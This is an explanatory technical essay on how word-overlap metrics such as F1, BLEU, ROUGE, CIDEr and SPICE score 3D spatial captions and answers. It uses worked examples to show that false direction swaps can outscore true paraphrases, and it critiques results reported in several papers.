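Word-level F1 treats two answers as bags of words and counts the words they share as true positives, so it gives partial credit where exact match gives none. If the reference is "left of the table" and the prediction is "right of the table", three of the four words in each answer match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The correct answer "left" scores lower than this wrong one, with an F1 of 0.40, because its precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.25.

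Word order doesn't affect F1 either. "The chair is left of the table" and "the table is left of the chair" have an F1 of 1, although they can't both be true from the same viewpoint. Scores such as BLEU, which compare runs of several words, are affected by some changes in word order.

Many evaluators remove very common words before scoring. Without "of" and "the", the wrong direction in the first example scores 0.50 instead of 0.75. But this can also remove the spatial relation. The English list of common words in NLTK, a popular software library, includes "above", "below", "in" and "on", so "above the table" and "below the table" both become "table" and match perfectly.

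Sousa and colleagues apply word-level F1 to whole explanations, after removing common words, and warn that it measures only surface agreement. Explanation length has a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.4's explanations are a quarter as long as the references, and they have the highest precision of the nine models (0.73), the lowest recall (0.19) and an F1 of 0.29.

### Sets of boxes

*ScanRefer* asks for one box per description. *Multi3DRefer* (Zhang, Gong and Chang, 2023) extends it to 61,926 descriptions, of which 13,178 fit several objects and 6,688 fit none. If a description such as "the chair to the right of the table" doesn't say where the viewer stands, annotators include every chair that fits from some position. A model that returns one of two such chairs gets an F1 of 0.67.

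Before counting, the evaluator has to decide which predicted box belongs to which object. Zhang and colleagues compute the IoU, or overlap, of every predicted box with every reference box. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total IoU, and pairs above a threshold count as true positives. Suppose a description fits three chairs and a model returns four boxes with these overlaps:

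| | Chair A | Chair B | Chair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Box 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The algorithm pairs box 1 with chair A, box 3 with B and box 4 with C. Box 2 is left over and counts as a false positive, even though it overlaps chair A well. At a threshold of 0.25 there are three true positives and one false positive, so F1 is 0.86. At 0.5, box 3 no longer matches chair B, which adds a false positive and a false negative. F1 falls to 0.57, although the model has found the same three chairs. The same procedure works for predicted room layouts, where the set contains walls, doors and windows.

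Removing the duplicate would raise the two scores to 1 and 0.67. *Multi-Object 3D Grounding with Dynamic Modules and Language-Informed Spatial Attention* (2024) identifies removing duplicates as a key factor in F1 on Multi3DRefer. It attributes the gain to better recall, but with one-to-one matching the gain should come mainly from better precision.

If no object fits the description and the model returns no boxes, the F1 formula gives 0/0. Zhang and colleagues set F1 to 1 in this case. If no object fits but the model returns any boxes, they set F1 to 0, so one stray box lowers the score as much as 20 would.

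How much this rule rewards caution depends on how the scores are averaged. The benchmark has five cases: no target, with or without another object of the same type in the room; one target, with or without such an object; and several targets. Zhang and colleagues call their overall score a micro-average, but it averages scores over descriptions instead of pooling the boxes. The last column gives the five cases equal weight, and the last row shows a model that never returns a box. All scores are F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

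| Model | No target, similar object present | Average over descriptions | Average over cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3DRef-CLIP | 39.4 | 38.4 | 47.5 |
| D3Net | 32.5 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| 3DJCG | 66.9 | 26.6 | 46.0 |
| 3DVG-Trans+ | 45.8 | 25.5 | 40.7 |
| No boxes | 100.0 | 8.1 | 40.0 |

D3Net scores higher than 3DJCG when all descriptions are weighted equally, but lower when each category of description is. 3DJCG does much better when no object matches the description, but it finds fewer of the described objects when they exist. With categories weighted equally, a model that never returns a box scores within a point of 3DVG-Trans+.

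## BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words and runs of words it shares with a reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the chair" is a 2-gram and "to the left of" is a 4-gram. Unlike word-level F1, BLEU and the most common forms of ROUGE give more credit when the shared words come in the same order.

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare machine translation systems. They designed it to score a whole set of translated sentences at once, ideally with several reference translations of each. Lin's *ROUGE* applied the idea to summaries in 2004. Lin tested it on summaries of about 10 to 400 words, with up to four references per text and 29 to 624 summaries per system. Answers in spatial tests are often a few words long with one or two references, and a single wrong word can reverse their meaning.

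### The formulas

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the prediction's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It counts each n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it, which is called clipping. If the reference contains "the" three times, the prediction "the the the the" gets a precision of 3/4, not 4/4. With p₁ to p₄ for the precisions of 1-grams to 4-grams, the usual version is

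BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the prediction is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise

BP = e^(1 − r/c)

where c is the length of the prediction and r the length of the reference. The penalty keeps a fragment such as "to the left of" from getting a perfect score. Evaluators often multiply the result by 100.

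ROUGE-N, in Lin's definition, is a recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the prediction. Many programs now report precision and F1 as well. ROUGE-L needs no fixed n. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a prediction of c words and a reference of r words,

P = LCS / c

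R = LCS / r

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The summarization contests that supplied Lin's data used a very large β, so only recall counted. Ignoring precision is reasonable if all systems write summaries of about the same length, but it rewards hedging in free-form answers. If the reference is "the chair is to the left of the table", the answer "the chair is to the left or right of the table" contains all nine reference words in order, so its recall is 1, and even its F1 is 0.90.

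### A false sentence that beats a true one

The table compares four predictions with the reference "the chair is to the left of the table". All describe the scene as viewed from the doorway. ROUGE-L is the F1 version.

| Prediction | True? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chair is to the right of the table | No | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
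| the table is to the left of the chair | No | 9/9 | 7/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| the table is to the right of the chair | Yes | 8/9 | 5/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| the chair is left of the table | Yes | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The first sentence differs from the reference only in the word "right". Only the n-grams containing that word fail to match, namely one single word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences. The product of the four n-gram precisions is 0.127, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is 0.60. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence contains eight of the nine words.

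The third sentence has the same meaning as the reference but differs from it in the second, sixth and ninth words. Every run of four words includes at least one of those positions, so no 4-gram matches and BLEU-4 is zero. The only matching 3-gram is "is to the", which carries no information about the scene. The longest common subsequence is "the is to the of the", which has six words but leaves out both objects and the direction.

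Reversing the direction or swapping the chair and the table makes the statement false, but doing both gives its converse, which is true. Each change reduces overlap with the reference, so a converse usually scores below either false version. The fourth sentence is true and leaves out only "to the", yet it also scores below the first. It loses the 4-grams that span the gap, and because it is two words shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty multiplies its BLEU by 0.75.

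Lin presents sensitivity to word order as an advantage of ROUGE-L. With the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so ROUGE-2 scores them the same. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. In our table, ROUGE-L also penalizes the sentence that exchanges the chair and the table, which has a perfect score on single words, but it penalizes the true converse more. ROUGE-S, another of Lin's variants, counts all pairs of words that occur in the same order, however far apart. It gives the direction swap 0.78 and the converse 0.47.

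The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates the weakness of BLEU with a chair that is "left of the table and red" in one sentence and "left of the table and green" in the other. This example doesn't test a spatial relation. Its BLEU-4 score of 0.86 is also higher than a typical direction swap would get, because the changed word comes last and breaks only one n-gram of each length. Another of their examples does test a relation. If the reference is "the lamp is behind the sofa", the true answer "the sofa is in front of the lamp" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.43, while the false answer "the lamp is in front of the sofa" gets 0.71. BLEU-4 is zero for both.

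### More references can help the wrong answer

Adding the converse to the references gives "the table is to the right of the chair" a perfect BLEU score, but it also raises the score of the false sentence "the chair is to the right of the table" from 0.60 to 0.96. An n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of the references, so the false sentence matches one reference on "the chair is to" and the other on "to the right of". Of its four-word sequences, only "right of the table" occurs in neither.

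ROUGE compares the prediction with each reference separately and takes the best score, so the false sentence stays at 0.89 and the converse rises to 1. Lin's software instead leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results, so that people's summaries can be scored on the same terms as a system's. With two references, this is the average of the two scores. The converse gets (0.67 + 1) / 2 = 0.83 and the false sentence gets (0.89 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.83, so a direction swap scores exactly as well as a word-for-word copy of one of the references.

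Extra references still help with differences in wording, such as "couch" and "sofa", but they work poorly for spatial relations because the converse of a statement contains the word that would make the original false.

### One-word answers and short test sets

If the reference is "left" and the model answers "left", p₁ is 1/1, but the answer contains no 2-grams, 3-grams or 4-grams, so the other three precisions are 0/0. A program that treats 0/0 as zero gives this correct answer a BLEU-4 of 0, while one that adds 1 to the counts for the longer n-grams gives it 1. Short phrases have this problem too. Of the four references for the ScanQA question about a couch, only "behind small round tables" is long enough to contain a 4-gram.

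Evaluators can avoid the undefined fractions by adding up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, as Papineni and colleagues intended. But then p₂, p₃ and p₄ depend only on the longer answers. Suppose 90 questions have one-word answers and ten have nine-word answers like the one above. Model A gets all 90 short answers right but reverses the direction in all ten long ones. Model B gives one wrong word for every short answer and gets every long answer right.

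| | Questions right | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Model B | 10 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

ROUGE-L, averaged over the answers, ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.99 and 0.10. When the reference and the answer are each one word, ROUGE-L is the same as exact match.

This helps explain why the two scores differ so much on ScanQA. *Lemon* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ScanQA results for six 3D models, with BLEU-4 scores between 11.5 and 15.4 and ROUGE-L scores between 35.2 and 45.1. The two metrics also rank the models differently. Chat-Scene scores higher than 3D-VisTA on BLEU-4 (14.3 against 13.1) but lower on ROUGE-L (41.6 against 42.7). Neither ranking shows which model is better at locating things, since many ScanQA questions ask about colours or types of object.

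Adding up the matches across sentences also gives a different result from averaging each sentence's BLEU score. If a model gives two correct answers, one identical to the reference and the other stating the true converse of its reference, its sentence scores average 0.50, while BLEU over the combined counts is 0.68.

### The same answers, scored by different programs

Smoothing replaces zero n-gram counts with small positive ones, so a sentence with no matching 4-grams doesn't automatically score 0. The choice of smoothing method greatly affects the scores of short texts. The true converse from our example scores 0 without smoothing, 0.19 if the program replaces a count of zero with 0.1, and 0.38 if it adds 1 to the numerator and denominator for all n-grams longer than one word. The direction swap scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66, higher than the true converse in each case.

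Punctuation has a similar effect. Suppose the reference ends with a full stop and an otherwise identical prediction doesn't. If the tokeniser (the program that splits text into words) removes punctuation, BLEU is 1. If it treats the full stop as a separate word, the brevity penalty lowers BLEU to 0.89. If it leaves the full stop attached, "table." and "table" count as different words and BLEU is 0.86. When both sentences end with a separate full stop, the score of the direction swap rises from 0.60 to 0.66, because the full stop adds matches without adding meaning.

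In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found that only 20% give enough detail to reproduce the evaluation and only 5% list the settings. About a third cite the software they used, and 76% of those citations are to packages that compute incorrect scores. Grusky also tested 17 packages against the original program. Only one matched it throughout, and that package comes with another of the same name that does not match it.

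He also measured how much the settings change a score, using summaries of news articles. Stemming, which reduces words such as "chairs" to "chair", raised ROUGE-L by 1.3 points, and failing to split the summaries into sentences lowered it by 11.2. The average gap between the top five models on that task was only 0.5 points. The sentence-splitting error doesn't affect one-sentence answers, but stemming can affect answers of any length.

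According to Grusky, nearly every paper on caption generation reports ROUGE-L with β = 1.2 instead of F1, apparently because someone misread two settings of the original program when writing the evaluation code for COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. Using β = 1.2 added 1.2 points in his news test, where recall was higher than precision. When a prediction and its reference have the same length, as in a direction swap, β makes no difference. Otherwise, the higher β favours long answers. If the reference is "left", the score for "on the left" rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the reference is "left of the table", the score for "left" falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Scores computed with the COCO code are comparable with each other, but not with F1 scores.

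### Early comparisons with human judgement

Lin compared ROUGE with human scores for summaries from three years of contests. For 100-word summaries of single documents, the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE-L and their average human scores was at least 0.83 in one year and 0.99 in the next. For 100-word summaries of several documents, it was only 0.49 to 0.65. Summaries of about ten words are the closest in length to a spatial answer. For these, ROUGE-1 reached 0.96 with one reference and ROUGE-4 only 0.64, which shows that longer n-grams predicted human scores poorly.

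The people in these tests judged how much of a reference summary's content each system had covered, which is close to what ROUGE counts. A summary that reversed one relation could still cover nearly all of that content. In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice, and he described a student project in which it was a poor predictor.

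For image captions, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, brought together several comparisons while introducing a score of their own. One used the 15 entries to a 2015 captioning contest plus a set of captions by people. The correlations below are between each score and three kinds of human judgement:

| Score | Share at least as good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
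| BLEU-1 | 0.24 | 0.72 | −0.54 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

The first column suggests that BLEU-4 is almost useless, but 16 data points are too few to be sure: the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.46 to 0.53. The second column is more favourable, and more relevant to whether a description is true. The negative correlations with detail are consistent with BLEU being a precision measure, which lowers the score for words that aren't in the reference, even when they are true. If a model writes "the chair is to the left of the table and faces it", which is true of our room, the three extra words lower its BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.71. Swapping the chair and the table in the reference sentence, which makes it false, lowers BLEU-4 to the same score.

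Agreement with human ratings is weaker for single captions than for these correctness averages. On the Flickr 8K photographs, the rank correlation with human ratings is 0.14 for BLEU-4 and 0.32 for both BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, compared with 0.73 between human raters. BLEU-4 probably does worst because many single captions share no 4-gram with the references.

Another test measured how often each metric gave the higher score to whichever of two captions people preferred. ROUGE-L matched people's choice 95.3% of the time when one caption was a human caption for a different picture, but only 60.3% of the time when both came from models (chance is 50%). A caption for the wrong picture usually names the wrong objects, while a caption with a direction swapped names the right ones, so the 95.3% figure is little evidence of how well ROUGE-L detects spatial errors.

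A caption for the wrong picture can still score well if it shares a stock phrase with the reference. Anderson and colleagues give an example where the shared phrase is spatial, with a girl "standing on top of a" tennis court and a giraffe "standing on top of a" green field. With the first caption as the reference, the second gets a BLEU-4 of 0.42, while the true converse about the chair gets zero.

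### Recent tests on 3D objects and spatial captions

Liang and colleagues compared BLEU and ROUGE with the ratings of a judge model, GPT-4, on captions of single 3D objects:

| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 16.91 | 19.48 | 33.42 |
| PointLLM | 17.09 | 20.99 | 44.27 |
| Lemon | 17.34 | 20.86 | 50.83 |

The ratings differ by 17 points and the BLEU-1 scores by less than half a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that n-gram scores are often unreliable for such captions because they penalize correct descriptions with a different structure. But BLEU-1 ranks the three models in the same order as GPT-4 does, so the scores may contain some of the same information on a much narrower scale. The paper gives no margins of error to show whether such small gaps are meaningful. Lemon is the paper's own model, GPT-4 rather than a person rated the captions, and the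 captions describe objects, not the relations between them.

A dataset of spatial captions gives more direct evidence. In *SADAMB*, Papadopoulos, Drakoulis and colleagues (2025) used a program to add sentences such as "a car is to the left of a person" to the COCO photographs, based on automatic estimates of what the objects are and how far away they are. They then trained several captioning models on these sentences. They point out that BLEU would still be high if a model wrote "left" instead of "right", so they also count how many of each model's sentences match a reference exactly. Their best model has a BLEU of 70.7 and a ROUGE of 79.6, but only 41.4% of its sentences match exactly.

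Those numbers are about what the formula predicts. The sentence about the car has nine words, with the direction in sixth place, so swapping the direction lowers its score exactly as much as in our example. If 41% of the sentences were perfect and all the others had only the direction wrong, BLEU would be about 78. The actual score was 70.7, so many of the wrong sentences probably also name a wrong object or contain some other small error. Some sentences counted as wrong may be correct, because the program discarded redundant descriptions and the converse of a reference could therefore be true but fail to match. The researchers also did not measure how often the automatic labels are mistaken.

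The models' rankings are more reliable than the size of their scores. Across the models, METEOR, a related score that also accepts synonyms, correlates at 0.87 to 0.95 with the share of exact matches, depending on how many sentences per picture are counted. BLEU and ROUGE correlate with each other at 0.99 or more. These models all learned the same small set of sentence patterns, so they differ mainly in how often they get an object or a direction wrong, and each such error lowers every score. A general-purpose vision-language model that describes spatial relations correctly but in different wording could rank below all of them on BLEU while making fewer spatial mistakes.

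## CIDEr and the scoring of 3D scene captions

BLEU and ROUGE give every matching word the same credit, whether it is "the" or "ottoman", while CIDEr gives more credit for rare words and phrases. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) proposed it in *CIDEr* to measure how closely an image caption resembles what most people write about the same picture. Researchers now also use it to score captions of 3D scenes and short answers about them.

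### The formula

The evaluator counts the n-grams in the prediction and in each reference, then gives each n-gram a weight:

weight = (its count in the sentence / number of n-grams in the sentence) × ln(M / d)

M is the number of images or objects in the test, and d is the number of them that have at least one reference containing the n-gram. An n-gram that occurs for every object gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0.

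The weights of all n-grams of one length form a vector g. CIDEr compares the prediction c with each reference s by the cosine of their vectors, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the sentences share no n-gram with any weight. It averages the cosines over the m references, then averages the results for n from 1 to 4:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σ g(c) · g(s) / (|g(c)| × |g(s)|)

CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) / 4

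Vedantam and colleagues also published a variant, CIDEr-D, because a model could raise its score by repeating words it was confident about:

CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σ e^(−(difference in length)² / 72) × min(g(c), g(s)) · g(s) / (|g(c)| × |g(s)|)

The minimum clips repeated n-grams, much as BLEU does. The exponential term penalizes a prediction that is longer or shorter than the reference. A difference of two words lowers the score against that reference by 5%, six words by 39% and twenty words by over 99%. CIDEr-D also skips stemming and multiplies the result by ten to bring it closer to the range of other scores.

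Papers usually multiply scores by 100 in their results tables. On that scale, the original CIDEr can't exceed 100, but CIDEr-D can reach 1,000. A "CIDEr" of 130 in such a table is therefore a CIDEr-D score, and it is far below the maximum.

### "Ottoman" outweighs "left"

Suppose the reference is "ottoman left of table" in a test with 500 objects. "Ottoman" occurs in the references for only one object, so its IDF weight is ln 500, or 6.2. "Left", "right", "table" and "chair" each occur in the references for half of the objects, so each has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. "Of" occurs in the references for every object, so its weight is zero.

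On single words, a caption with the wrong direction, "ottoman right of table", has a cosine of 0.99 with the reference, because "ottoman" has nearly all the weight. A caption with the wrong object, "chair left of table", has a cosine of only 0.13. Getting the direction wrong therefore barely lowers the cosine, although the direction may be the only part of the phrase that tests spatial reasoning.

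Longer n-grams partly correct this. "Ottoman left" and "ottoman right" are different 2-grams, and both are rare. If every n-gram containing "ottoman" has a weight of 6.2 and every other n-gram occurs for one object in ten, the full CIDEr is 0.27 for the direction swap and 0.19 for the wrong object. The direction swap still scores higher, but by much less than with single words alone.

### Right surroundings, wrong object

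In a longer caption, naming the wrong object can lower the score less than getting the spatial relation wrong. From the doorway of our living room, a true description of the table is "the table is behind the ottoman and in front of the lamp". The table below lists the scores of three other captions against this one. The scores use the single-word weights above and assume that "lamp" appears in the captions of one object in 20, "behind" and "front" in those of one in ten, and "and" and "in" in those of half. For simplicity, all longer n-grams have equal weight.

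| Prediction | True? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chair is behind the ottoman and in front of the lamp | No | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| the table is behind the footstool and in front of the lamp | Yes | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| the table is in front of the ottoman and behind the lamp | No | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

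The first caption describes the wrong object but gets the highest score. "Table" and "chair" are common in indoor scans, so confusing them barely changes the single-word cosine, and few longer n-grams contain the word because it comes so early. The second caption is true but uses a rare synonym, which lowers its score much more. The third reverses both relations but still gets a perfect single-word score because it contains exactly the same words as the reference.

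### The references change the score

CIDEr computes its weights from all the references in the test set, so the same caption and reference can get a different score in another test set. With only one object in the test set, M and d are both 1, so every weight is zero and even a perfect caption scores zero.

Common spatial words also count for less when each object has more reference descriptions. Suppose "left" appears in 13% of individual descriptions. With one description per object, its logarithm is 2.0. With five, if people choose their words independently, about half of the objects have "left" in at least one description, and the logarithm falls to 0.69.

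With only one reference, a true caption that mentions other facts scores low. Adding a second reference can help, but it also lowers the score of a caption identical to the first, because CIDEr averages over references instead of taking the best match. Suppose the references are "the chair is to the left of the table" and "the table is to the right of the chair", and all n-grams have equal weight. An exact copy of either scores 0.71. The false caption "the chair is to the right of the table" scores 0.69, because it shares many n-grams with both.

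CIDEr penalizes correct one-word answers. If the reference and the model's answer are both "left", the single-word cosine is 1, but there are no two-, three- or four-word sequences to match, so CIDEr is 1/4, which appears as 250 in a results table. Word rarity has no effect, because the cosine between two one-word vectors is either 1 or 0. On a test with only one-word answers, the reported CIDEr is therefore the percentage accuracy multiplied by 2.5.

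SQA3D comes close to this. Halacheva, Zaech and colleagues (2026), in *P3-VLM*, compare several 3D models on it, including their own P3-VLM, the earlier GaussianVLM by some of the same researchers, and LL3DA, which works on point clouds:

| Model | Refined exact match | Multiplied by 2.5 | Reported CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL3DA | 43.3 | 108.3 | 107.2 |
| LEO | 50.9 | 127.3 | 124.7 |
| GaussianVLM | 51.4 | 128.5 | 129.6 |
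| P3-VLM | 51.8 | 129.5 | 130.4 |

On SQA3D, CIDEr adds almost no information beyond exact match, so a reader who treats the two scores as separate evidence for a model is counting nearly the same evidence twice.

A similar CIDEr can mean something quite different on another test. *GaussianVLM* (Halacheva, Zaech et al., 2025) introduces 1,000 questions about how many objects of a kind a room contains. The model's CIDEr on these questions is 120.0, but its accuracy is 24.1% and its exact match is 9.3%. If the answers were single words, an exact match of 9.3% would give a CIDEr of only about 23. Most of the score must come from partial matches, probably on words other than the number.

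GaussianVLM's captions of whole scenes get a CIDEr of 0.8, while its answers in a dialogue task get 270.1. CIDEr's length penalty may explain much of the low score, since two good descriptions of a room can differ by twenty words. Scores this close to zero are also unreliable. When the researchers removed one of the model's inputs, CIDEr on scene captions rose from 0.8 to 2.5, while BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE and sentence similarity all fell.

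### Captions that need a box

In Scan2Cap, a model has to find the objects as well as describe them, so Chen and colleagues combine the two tasks in one score. For a caption score m and an overlap threshold k,

m@kIoU = (m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + … + m_N u_N) / N

where u is 1 if the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and reference boxes is greater than k, and 0 otherwise. CIDEr@0.5 is this score with CIDEr as m and 0.5 as k.

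A single score doesn't show how well a model locates objects and how well it describes them. A model that places every box well, with captions that average 40, scores 40. So does a model that places only half its boxes well, if the captions for those boxes average 80. The score also depends on N, which Chen and colleagues define as the number of "ground truth or detected" boxes. If a room has 100 objects and a model returns only 50 boxes, all accurate, with captions that average 80, it scores 40 when N counts the real objects and 80 when N counts the detected ones.

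The original Scan2Cap model's CIDEr falls from 56.8 to 39.1 when the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, even though the captions and boxes stay the same. CIDEr and BLEU-4 both fall by about 31%, but METEOR falls by only 16% and ROUGE by 19%. The falls would probably be more similar if every caption with a rejected box scored zero. The program may instead replace those captions with an empty one whose start and end markers still match the reference.

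Chen and colleagues also checked by hand 100 captions from each of three systems. Two of the systems received the true boxes, so only the third could lose points for poor boxes. The 2D system describes a rendered picture of the object instead of the 3D scan.

| System | CIDEr@0.5 | Object type right | Spatial relations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D captions, true boxes | 58.4 | 69% | 37% |
| 3D captions, true boxes | 68.0 | 85% | 76% |
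| 3D captions, predicted boxes | 39.1 | 84% | 69% |

The second system's share of correct relations is double the first's, but its CIDEr is only 16% higher, though CIDEr still ranks the two correctly. The third system describes relations correctly almost twice as often as the first, yet its CIDEr is 19 points lower because of its boxes. The samples are small, and each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, but a gap of more than 30 points is much larger than that.

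The scores of later models depend on boxes in the same way. Zemskova and Yudin (2024), in *3DGraphLLM*, report that their model has a CIDEr@0.5 of 95.2 when given the true division of the scene into objects, and 82.9 and 72.4 when given objects from two automatic methods. Part of that drop may come from worse captions, because the model also uses the detected objects as input.

### A caption that scored zero

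Zemskova and Yudin argue that n-gram scores are inadequate for evaluating the free wording of language models. They add that a correct description can get a CIDEr score of zero.

Zemskova and Yudin's example is not entirely convincing. The model's caption, "This is a white toilet. It is to the right of the shower curtain.", scored zero, which they attribute to different wording and spatial cues in the references. But one of the five references also starts with "This is a white toilet", so wording alone is unlikely to explain a score of exactly zero. The predicted box may have overlapped the toilet too little, in which case any caption would have scored zero.

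It is also unclear whether the caption is correct. One reference puts the toilet to the left of the shower, and another puts a bathtub to its right. The caption can agree with these references only if it describes the room from the opposite side.

### Fluent captions and correct names

In the GaussianVLM paper, Halacheva and colleagues stopped using CIDEr and BLEU-4 for captions of single objects because a long caption can name the wrong object and still score well by describing the surroundings correctly. They also say that both metrics reward frequent n-grams, which is wrong about CIDEr, since it gives those the least weight. But that low weight is also why confusing a table with a chair lowers the CIDEr score so little.

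The researchers kept ROUGE and METEOR. METEOR matches words by exact form, stem or synonym, and favours recall and unbroken runs of matches. Neither metric solves the problem. The false caption about the chair between the ottoman and the lamp still has a ROUGE-L of 0.92. They also kept CIDEr for scene captions, where its scores were close to zero.

The newer P3-VLM paper tests how well such scores reflect whether a model names the right object. The captions describe objects in Nr3D. A language model extracted the object named in each caption, and the researchers compared it with the correct label. People checked 5% of the outputs and found no extraction errors. The blind model received the coordinates of the object's box but no scan, and the researchers had trained it to name objects from those coordinates alone.

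| Model | METEOR | ROUGE | Right object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 17.9 | 21.3 | 36.4% |
| LL3DA | 5.8 | 9.9 | 47.7% |
| GaussianVLM | 20.8 | 48.2 | 46.2% |
| P3-VLM | 18.6 | 16.4 | 52.1% |

GaussianVLM's ROUGE of 48.2 looks like a copying error. It is identical to the model's sentence similarity in the same table, and the GaussianVLM paper gives its ROUGE on Nr3D as 19.2. The uncorrected score is almost three times P3-VLM's, although P3-VLM names the right object more often. With the correction, the blind model has the highest ROUGE of the four and names the right object least often, so the results still count against ROUGE.

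The blind model also beats LL3DA on METEOR, by 17.9 to 5.8, but LL3DA's result is suspicious too. The GaussianVLM paper reports a METEOR of 5.8 for LL3DA on Nr3D and 51.6 on ScanRefer, even though LL3DA names the right object about equally often on both (47.7% and 48.0%). GaussianVLM's own METEOR is also lower on Nr3D, but only by a factor of 2.5. The format or length of LL3DA's captions on Nr3D may be lowering its score.

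Halacheva and colleagues write that several models with competitive n-gram scores name the right object less often than the blind model, but in their table all three models with a scan do better than the blind one. The table also has no CIDEr column, so it is only indirect evidence about CIDEr. Naming the right object is not a spatial test either, since a caption that correctly names a chair but puts it on the wrong side of the table still gets full credit for naming it.

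CIDEr is still a headline measure. *ExCap3D* (Yeshwanth, Rozenberszki and Dai, 2025) summarizes its captioning model's progress as CIDEr gains of 17% for whole objects and 124% for their parts. Those percentages don't show what share of captions became correct.

### Agreement with people

The best argument for CIDEr is that it agreed with people more often than older scores did. Vedantam and colleagues showed people a reference and two other captions and asked which of the two was more similar to the reference. They repeated this for up to 48 references per picture, and the caption that won more often counted as the better one. These are the percentages of pairs in which each score picked the same winner, on one of their two sets of pictures:

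| Score | Two human captions | One human caption for another picture | Human and machine | Two machine captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 63.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 66.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 64.4 |
| METEOR | 65.2 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| CIDEr | 71.8 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 72.2 |

CIDEr had the lowest agreement when a human caption competed with a machine caption, but it led by 4.5 points or more on the two hardest comparisons. Over all pairs, it reached 84%. In a separate test with 24 references, it reached 82%, while people reached 90%. Agreement fell significantly when the rarity weights were removed.

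These results are limited evidence about spatial captions. CIDEr did best with 48 references per picture, while ScanRefer has about five per object. With five, METEOR agreed with people more often than CIDEr did on this set of pictures, though CIDEr was ahead on the other. The machine captions also came from systems built before 2015, which made cruder mistakes than current models.

More importantly, the people in this test compared sentences without seeing the picture, so they judged whether a caption resembled what others had written, not whether it was true. A caption that swaps "left" and "right" can resemble the reference very closely, so a metric can agree well with these judgments and still miss the error. The hand check of Scan2Cap captions is more relevant to spatial relations, even with only 100 captions per system, because the checkers judged the relations themselves.

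## Sentence similarity and language models as judges

Scores that count shared words give little credit to a paraphrase of the reference. Evaluators now often use sentence similarity instead, which compares vectors representing whole texts, or have a language model grade the text. An earlier method, SPICE, compares the objects and relations that each text mentions.

### SPICE: comparing facts

SPICE, by Anderson and colleagues, uses a parser to break each caption into objects, attributes and relations. The reference "the chair is to the left of the table" becomes three facts: (chair), (table) and (chair, left of, table). The score is the F1 over these facts. The direction swap, "the chair is to the right of the table", matches both objects but not the relation, so its F1 is 0.67.

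A relation with one wrong element gets no credit. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are too common to deserve credit when they link the wrong objects. But the rule also denies credit to the relation in the true converse, "the table is to the right of the chair", because (table, right of, chair) is not in the reference, so the converse also scores 0.67.

Adding the converse as a second reference helps with SPICE, unlike with BLEU. SPICE merges the facts from both references into one set of four. Either true sentence matches three of them and scores 0.86, while the direction swap matches only the two objects and scores 0.57.

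SPICE also accepts synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, so "footstool" should match "ottoman". Its weak point is the parser. SPICE treats every noun as an object, and "left" is a noun in "to the left of", so its actual list of facts may differ from the one above.

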